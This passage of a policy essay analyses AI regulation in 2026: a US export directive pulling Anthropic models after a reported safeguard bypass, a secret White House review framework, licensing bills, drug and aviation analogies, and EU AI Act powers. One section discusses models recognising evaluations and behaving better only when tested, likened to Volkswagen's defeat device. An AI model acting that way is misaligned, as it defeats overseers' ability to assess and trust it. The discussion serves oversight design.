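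The larger legal problem is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and Fable's users see only its answers, never its weights, architecture or code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies still rely on, Commerce treated remote use of software as a service outside export control. It also wrote in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. This suggests that at least some legislators thought Commerce lacked that power.

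The government could answer that access is enough for distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of using to extract its models' capabilities. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak because, for ordinary software, the rules on deemed exports exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has suggested a different theory, that a model's individual answers count as controlled technology when they contain information needed to make a controlled item. But the letter imposed its requirement on the models themselves and mentioned no such items.

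Commerce might have had a stronger legal basis for the order if it had kept a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that put model weights on the export control list. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, a year before the order.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's statutory authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before the courts had settled whether the legal theory behind them was valid.

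### Trusted partners first

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

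The government let Mythos 5, the less protected version, back first. Officials knew who would be using it, whereas Fable was open to anyone and relied on its filter. This order made sense if the government doubted the filter. Fable came back after 30 June, once Anthropic had worked with the government on the model's security, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

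On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, only to a small group of partners. It had already shown the models to the government and shared the partners' names with officials. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes officials as approving the participants one by one. OpenAI called the limited preview a "short-term step" towards broad release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. It made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July.

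Commerce is not known to have sent OpenAI a letter. It didn't need to, because OpenAI had watched a competitor lose its newest product in an afternoon, on legal grounds that could apply equally to any model offered online. A delay of about two weeks with the government's goodwill was much better for OpenAI than an indefinite one without it. The preview also followed the pattern of section 3, with early government access and a jointly chosen list of partners, more than a month before the framework existed. Google said on 21 July that it, too, had given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

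### A framework that only participants can read

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was finished by the deadline. Axios could not learn what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, but they had no plan to publish it. Axios reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

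Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. According to 高, five Democratic senators had written to the White House before the meeting to ask what standards the government used to judge models and what had justified the export controls on Anthropic. Five weeks after the controls ended, some senators still had no adequate explanation of them.

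There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. It may contain attack techniques, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them. Those reasons do not apply to the procedural rules on which developers are covered, how long a review takes, who picks the partners and what a company can do if it disagrees. The executive order classifies only the benchmark, and it neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework.

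Secrecy also favours the companies that saw the preview of the framework, as Stan (2026) argued in September in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. At the time, a coalition from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published. Most developers of open models had not seen the preview. A start-up that wants to build a model near the threshold has to guess at rules that its largest competitors have read.

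One part of the contents became known when *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review would leave out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Presidential advisers told companies at the meeting that the government would not, for now, ask for voluntary tests of such models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued that open models strengthen competition and cyber defence. The exemption is hard to defend as a safety measure. The government had just had a hosted model switched off, but it could not do the same with an open model, so a review before release is most useful for the models this one exempts.

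The White House still had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when Adam Conner wrote about it on the legal site Lawfare, and there was no sign of it by early December. The administration had also added another voluntary arrangement, an accord that six companies signed in September. On 3 December its AI task force agreed deadlines with the companies, which promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

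### The charge of de facto licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. No US law requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model, and the executive order disclaims any such requirement. The charge is that the government achieved the same effect by other means. The government's procedures varied considerably in how much choice they left the developer.

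| Procedure | Basis | Could the developer refuse? | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Contract | Yes | Some reports, until officials paused them |
| Review under section 3 | Executive order | Yes, but not the NSA's designation | The order, but neither the benchmark nor the framework |
| Directive of 12 June | Export control law | No | The letter, after Bloomberg published it |
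| GPT-5.6 preview | Government request | Yes in law, at some risk in practice | OpenAI's announcement |

The 12 June directive was legally a licence requirement, but only for two named models and only for foreign users. The GPT-5.6 preview is better evidence for Conner's charge, because a company asked officials to accept its list of customers when it had no legal duty to do so. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described this to 高 as a system of "soft compliance". In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

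The label fits less well in other respects. A developer of open models needs no approval at all. No developer is known to have declined the review and then suffered for it, so the threat behind the voluntary procedure is still inferred from one case. Anthropic and OpenAI also lacked things that an applicant for an ordinary licence has, such as published criteria and an official whose job is to decide. 高 reported in August that the White House had put no single department or official in charge. The national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together. Developers therefore had many of the burdens of licensing without its main benefit to them, which is knowing what they must show and to whom.

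### Speed without a statute

The best case for the directive starts with how officials may have seen the situation on 12 June. They had a report that anyone with an account could get round the safeguards on a model that its own developer, two months earlier, had thought too dangerous to sell. Every hour of access gave attackers another chance to learn the method, and a public explanation would have taught it to more of them. Congress could not have passed a law in time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI may change beyond recognition in the years that legislation takes. If the order was a mistake, customers lost a product for 18 days, which is less serious than an attack on a hospital or a power grid that nobody could undo. Mayer Brown said that Commerce had used the tools it had and could still write more precise controls later.

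These arguments justify acting before explaining, but they give much less support to the silence that followed. Once Fable was offline, the emergency was over, and Commerce could have described its standard in general terms without describing the bypass. For example, Mayer Brown suggests publishing the technical parameters that concern the government as an entry in a part of the export control list reserved for new technologies. Every developer would then have known roughly what kind of jailbreak could lead to a recall. Without such a description, the companies could learn from the episode only that it was wise to consult officials before a launch.

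Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out improper motives, though there may have been none. Rozenshtein described the directive as "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, which was fighting that decision in court. A company had prompted the government's action, and the public learned neither the company's reasons nor the government's. Anthropic agrees that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this power should come from a statute, with a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

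Anthropic could challenge the order only in court. It had no hearing before the letter took effect, and the executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A customer filed the only known lawsuit, 11 days into the shutdown. A frontier developer has reason not to sue a government whose approval it will want for its next model, so an untested legal theory may stand simply because the companies it affects prefer to negotiate.

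The directive was still effective as a means of control, since two models went offline worldwide within hours of one letter. But this depended on circumstances the government had not created. Anthropic was an American company, it obeyed an order it disagreed with, and it had not published the weights. If it had published them on 9 June, the letter could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies but would not have affected those already abroad.

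## Proposals to require a licence before release

The directive of June 2026 applied to two named models and relied on laws passed for other purposes. A licensing statute would cover every developer above some threshold and set out in advance what each must show before releasing a model. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would let the government stop a dangerous model, and one that would require approval before release. Under any of these bills, someone would have to decide what evidence to accept about a model that nobody can fully explain.

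### How the idea began

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and that the abilities then spread. They therefore wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report, and enforce compliance. The standards would require developers to assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, base the decision to release on the findings, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. The strictest means of enforcement they considered was a licence for release, and perhaps also for training.

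### Anthropic's framework, clause by clause

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations mainly for the US federal government. The company had supported state laws that require developers to publish their safety practices, but argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough.

The rules would apply to a company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. With a capability threshold, the regulator would need good tests even to determine which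 companies the law covers.

Developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and automated research and development that could speed up the other three. Anthropic chose these risks because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and because frontier models could plausibly enable it soon. By contrast, the White House's voluntary review covers only cyberattack abilities.

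Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and a "system card", a summary of tests and results, whenever it released a materially more capable model. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would also have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the company's most capable models, question its staff and publish a review. But these provisions do not require the review to be finished before a release. Anthropic itself launched four versions of its most capable model between April and November 2026, so under a six-monthly cycle one or two of them could be on sale before an outsider had assessed them.

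The power to block comes with a choice of designs. In one, a government agency could act on four grounds:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards working.

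The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from releasing more models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Separate penalties for skipping evaluations or failing to report incidents would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, though Anthropic gives no figures.

The framework also sets no numerical threshold for "significant risk". It follows California's law in defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one, and leaves the evaluator to judge how much risk is too much.

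Anthropic also suggests several limits on the agency. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders allowed when a catastrophe is imminent. It would have to treat equally capable models alike. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to explain in June why it restricted Fable 5 and not GPT-5.5. The agency might also be barred from acting on its own assessment of risk, which would protect companies from an official with a grudge. But if government testers found that a model could help build a weapon and the company's evaluator had missed it, the agency could act only by showing that the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time or access. Anthropic would like a government agency to eventually be able to do the evaluations itself, which would solve this problem.

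Under this design, a developer may release a model unless the agency has grounds to intervene, so it is not strictly a licensing system. The government still bears most of the burden of proof.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill places more duties on larger developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold, must publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the government of serious incidents. Larger companies must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire an independent verification organisation (IVO)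 licensed by the Commerce Department.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the inspector, called an IVO, holds the licence. An IVO loses its licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives inspectors a reason to be strict. They would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each, but estimating the probability of a risk that has never materialised is close to guesswork.

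The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, and violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way, which would rule out much of what the government improvised in June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the July version as "a visibility bill at heart" with strong enforcement powers.

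The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the compute and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This works against the bill's purpose, because if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less compute, the law would cover fewer of those models until Congress amended it.

On the same day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order developers to use this ability on a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the power as arising when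 a deployed model causes such harm, and reports fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. Under that second description, officials could not use the power to prevent a first catastrophe, because they would have to wait until a model had caused one.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had proposed making government testing compulsory. His Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a briefing by the law firm King & Spalding. Developers would not need the agency's approval, and it could not make them fix anything. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill for mandatory reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Republican,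 objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Earlier that month the Senate had blocked an attempt by John Kennedy, also a Republican, to advance a similar bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by the same procedure, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

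A single objection reveals little about how a majority would vote, but legislation by the ordinary route was not making progress either. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a group of senators had been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that those talks had stalled by 29 September. That day, the heads of the leading AI companies signed their voluntary accord with President Trump, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

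Stronger proposals followed in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a draft SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Only MONITOR has a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before each release. It would write into law much of what Conner called de facto licensing.

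SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies to test models against government standards before internal or public use. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the proposal's biggest problem.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is a short, unsigned policy paper that circulated in November. Senator Maria Cantwell outlined a similarly titled plan in October, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), but nothing in the November paper attributes it to her. The paper's central proposal is a public hazard scale for models, with required safeguards at each level. Several federal agencies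 would write the scale and the safeguards within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check the safeguards during each model's development. The proposal borrows from nuclear safety and laboratory biosafety levels, but AI examiners would have to infer the hazard level from tests, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh radioactive material and biosafety officers usually know which organism a laboratory holds. The paper gives the examiners no explicit power to stop a release, and its penalties concern AI for military and intelligence use.

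| Proposal | Must a developer get approval before release? | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | No | Commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees from 23 July; Trahan has since revised it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Homeland security secretary | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| Secure AI Act | No, but the NSA gets 21 days' access | Nobody | Introduced in the Senate |
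| MONITOR Act | Yes | The new regulator | Schiff announced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | It must meet federal standards | Commerce secretary | Discussion draft |
| November framework | No | Not specified | Policy paper, not a bill |

None of these proposals is law. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Why drug approval can do without an explanation

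Quartz reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, which all face binding safety rules because they can kill many people. Medicines are the closest precedent for approving something that nobody fully understands. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still debate how it works. Drug regulators can accept this because they approve a drug based on its effects on patients in trials.

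Drug licensing depends on the drug on sale being the same as the drug in the trial. A lithium carbonate tablet made next year will be chemically the same as one made today. A model's weights can be just as fixed, but people use a whole product, which includes filters, instructions, software tools and the computing time the model gets for each answer. Developers change these constantly, and sometimes replace the model itself under the same name, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A licence would therefore have to describe the entire product and lapse when the developer changed it materially. Similarly, the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act treats adding a feature, letting users fine-tune a model or publishing its weights as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new risk assessment.

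Trials must also resemble actual use. Drug companies test a blood-pressure drug on people with high blood pressure, who are roughly similar to the patients who later take it. A general-purpose model has no such defined group of users. Some users will also search deliberately for the rare request that gets past its safeguards, and will share what they find. A drug's rare side effect occurs more or less at random among patients, whereas anyone can repeat a successful jailbreak until the developer blocks it. The resulting harm can also reach people who never used the model.

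Regulators can withdraw a drug whose dangers appear after it goes on sale. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Hosted AI models are easier to withdraw than drugs because their developer can switch them off within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall published weights.

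A frontier model therefore meets the first condition if the licence is strict about changes, and the third if the developer hosts the model and keeps the weights secure. The second condition is the hardest to meet.

### What aviation certification adds

Regulators expect a failure that would destroy a large passenger aircraft to occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. Testing cannot show that a design meets this target, because one aircraft would have to fly for some 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours. Engineers show it by analysing the design instead. If two hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and nothing can disable both at once, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. This argument depends on knowing how the parts work and why they fail separately.

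AI developers also stack protections, so that a separate classifier may catch a dangerous request that the model fails to refuse. If each misses one dangerous request in a hundred and their failures are independent, together they should miss one in ten thousand. But both are trained networks, and an attacker can write a single prompt that defeats both. Without understanding why each one fails, nobody can be confident in the combined estimate.

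Aviation regulators assess software by examining how engineers produced it. For the most critical systems, developers trace the code back to written requirements and show that their tests exercise its logic. A trained network cannot be traced this way because nobody wrote a requirement for each weight. Aviation's organisational arrangements carry over more easily: an approved process for making changes, compulsory fault reports, and investigators who are independent of both the manufacturer and the regulator.

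Aviation also shows that a regulator with the power to refuse approval may lack the information to use it well. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do part of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing did not fully inform the agency of how it had expanded a flight-control program on the 737 MAX, and that program contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The agency then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

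### What 3,000 clean tests prove

If a model safely handles all 3,000 dangerous requests in a regulator's test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A model that fails in a fraction *p* of cases has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean result at that confidence level. The answer is very close to 3 divided by *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

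If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the regulator can put an upper bound of about 0.1% on its failure rate. That would be reassuring for many products, but a popular model answers a great many requests. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 100 million uses of the kind that the regulator tested would produce 100,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to show whether it is. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses, the regulator would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

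Automated tests can be run many times at low cost, but the most important tests often cannot. For example, studying whether a model helps novices with laboratory work takes weeks of people's time. A regulator that wants to rule out rare failures therefore has to rely on something besides repeated testing, such as limits on who may use the model or monitoring that detects the first failure and prevents a second.

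The calculation also assumes that testers draw their requests from the same range as real users and that they recognise failures. An attacker breaks the first assumption by choosing inputs that are far more likely than average to succeed. For malicious use, the time skilled people take to find a successful input is a better measure than the average failure rate, which is why developers report hours of red-teaming. But a thousand hours without a success is weak evidence of what many more people will find in a month.

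### When a model recognises the test

The bound on the failure rate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests. Models can increasingly distinguish the two situations. If a model does so and acts differently, its failure rate in use could be anything, and more tests of the same kind will not help.

Partial recognition also weakens the evidence from tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but behaves in the other 10% as it would with real users. Only about 300 of the 3,000 tests are then informative, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognises 99%, about 30 informative tests remain and the bound is nearly 10%. In practice the regulator does not know what percentage the model recognises, so it cannot correct the bound.

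A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, need not involve any plan to deceive. Test prompts are often tidier than real ones, with invented company names and implausibly convenient evidence, and a model may have seen published tests in its training data. Whether the model is scheming or has only learned to be cautious with such prompts, the tests used to grant a licence may not show how it will behave after release.

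Car regulators have faced a deliberate version of this problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by attaching instruments to cars in ordinary traffic.

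Evaluators can rely less on staged tests by replaying real user requests, with personal details removed, or by releasing a model first to a limited group and watching what it does. They can also look in the model's activations for signs that it recognises a test, then suppress those signs to see whether its behaviour changes. This last method requires some explanation of how the model works, since evaluators have to know what the activations mean. Under a licensing scheme, a regulator could require such checks and discount good results if there is evidence that the model behaves differently when tested. In Anthropic's framework, the agency could act on such evidence only if a risk assessment or evaluation had led to a finding of significant risk.

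### Delay, incumbents and capture

The US Food and Drug Administration usually takes ten months or more to review a new drug. At that pace, a frontier model would be three or four versions out of date before it went on sale. Delay also reduces safety, because defenders go without a better tool while attackers may get a foreign or open-weight model. The American proposals that set a review period therefore allow only weeks. But a short deadline can make a review meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, under a plan for compulsory testing by CAISI, developers could release a model if the agency ran out of time, so the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity. CAISI's capacity was already in doubt in June.

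Licensing in stages is a better way to deal with delay. A developer could release a model quickly to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and then to the public once the regulator had seen how it behaved. Each stage would provide evidence for the next under conditions much closer to real use. This would still be slower than what companies do now, and people who think the risks are small will reasonably see the wait as wasted time.

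Licensing also tends to protect established companies, which can afford lawyers and evaluators. The proposals therefore exempt smaller developers, and Anthropic's framework would not cover a start-up with modest revenue and spending. But an exempt company that copies much of a leading model's ability through distillation may have a dangerous product and no duties. Legislators cannot fully close this gap without burdening newcomers, and a threshold based on capabilities would only change which newcomers are burdened.

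Another danger is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI is especially exposed to it because the companies employ most of the experts, officials may hope to work for them later, and the companies help write the rules. Anthropic's framework, for example, would bind both Anthropic and its competitors, and a company is likely to propose obligations it already expects to meet.

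Some of the proposals try to limit this. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers choose the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Under the FRONTIER Act, a congressional watchdog would report each year on whether the IVOs remain independent of the industry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. These measures are sensible, but they do not resolve a basic conflict: reducing an agency's discretion leaves less for a hostile politician to abuse, but makes the agency more dependent on evaluators who earn their income from the industry. The events of June showed that political misuse is at least plausible, so there is a case for accepting some of that dependence and paying for public testers who can check the evaluators' results.

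### What the US Constitution allows

Congress has broad power to regulate interstate commerce, and few lawyers doubt that it could impose safety rules on a commercial AI service. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is a greater obstacle to licensing, because US courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges held that licensing the export of encryption source code violated the amendment, but the full court withdrew that decision and the government then relaxed its rules, so the question remained open. A developer could argue that publishing a model's weights is also speech, or that the model's answers are.

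Supporters of licensing reply that a licence based on what a model can do, such as hacking into a power station, regulates a function and not an opinion. That argument is stronger for a hosted service than for published weights, and much weaker if officials may refuse a licence because of the political views in a model's output. In any case, the law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it had narrow criteria, short deadlines for decisions and quick access to a judge, which courts have required of other permit systems that affect speech.

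The Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic importance, so a regulator could not easily base a licensing system on a vague statute. In 2024 the court also held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud in its own tribunal, because the accused had a right to a jury. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of a similar ruling by having the attorney general seek penalties in an ordinary court, as the FRONTIER Act does for breaches of its reporting and verification duties.

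### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argued that the law should apply to large developers as organisations rather than to particular models. A developer would be covered if, for example, its yearly spending on AI research and development passed a threshold. They considered training compute a poor guide to danger, partly because developers increasingly improve a model after its main training run. Much of the risk also arises from how the company behaves, including how well it protects its models' weights and what it does with models it has not released, which a release licence cannot cover.

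This approach also suits a product that keeps changing, because a regulator that supervises the company does not have to decide whether each update makes a new model. Over years, it can learn which managers to believe. Bank regulation works partly this way, with examiners who continuously monitor the largest banks. The November framework explicitly borrows this idea, and the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators resemble these examiners.

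Supervisors can find problems at a company without deciding what to do about them. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Even if an AI company has a good general record, someone must still decide whether it may release a particular model on a given day. Supervising only companies that spend above a threshold also misses a small company with a dangerous model, and supervising companies does not affect people who already have a copy of the weights.

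Legislators can combine the two. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act already pair a compute threshold with tests of a company's size. A regulator could continuously supervise a company's security, internal use and the honesty of its reports, and reserve its power to block releases for the few it could not reverse, most clearly the publication of a frontier model's weights. Yet the White House's voluntary review exempts open-weight models, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let developers publish such weights without approval.

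## The European Union's legal powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, inspect a frontier model, restrict its sale and fine its developer. Developers do not need a licence to release a general-purpose model, but they have legal duties from the start, and the Commission can act after release if they neglect them. The Commission enforces these duties through a department called the AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

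### Which models carry the extra duties

Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Suppliers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of the AI Act, defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and significantly affects the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

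Officials could not sort models with that definition alone, so Article 51 adds a compute threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, the same threshold as in Anthropic's proposal. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, and can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or number of users. It can raise or lower the threshold as technology changes, whereas the American FRONTIER Act would only let officials raise theirs.

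Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must:

1. test the model with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
3. record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
4. protect the model, and the buildings and machines that hold it, against theft and attack.

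The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the main risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The White House's voluntary review covers far fewer risks. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

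### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how soon "without undue delay" is. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. A company that signs its safety chapter writes down which risks it will accept and gives the AI Office a report on each covered model around the time of release. The company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it, and a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five.

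Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still meet the duties and show in some other way that it does. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information.

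The code can change faster than a statute, which suits a technology that changes every few months. But it largely leaves each company to define its own acceptable level of risk. The AI Office can object to a level it considers too high, but it has to make that case itself because the law sets no numerical limit.

### The powers, article by article

| Article | What the Commission can do | Conditions |
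|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine the developer | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

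For an evaluation under Article 92, the AI Office can demand access to a model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Before demanding access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its obligations, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also require new safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. In the text that the European Commission's *Article 93* reproduces, only the demand for safeguards depends on an evaluation. Read literally, that text lets the Commission have a model taken off the market without testing it first, though a court would probably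 expect strong evidence for such a drastic step. If a company offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The same maximum applies to companies that withhold information or access. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for them, but that figure comes from Article 99, which concerns false answers to other authorities.

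Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, and the fine gives the request force. Officials cannot themselves switch off a model on a company's servers. The developer has protections that Anthropic lacked in June. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a passage that gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product inspection. These include at least ten working days to respond before a decision, except in urgent cases. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

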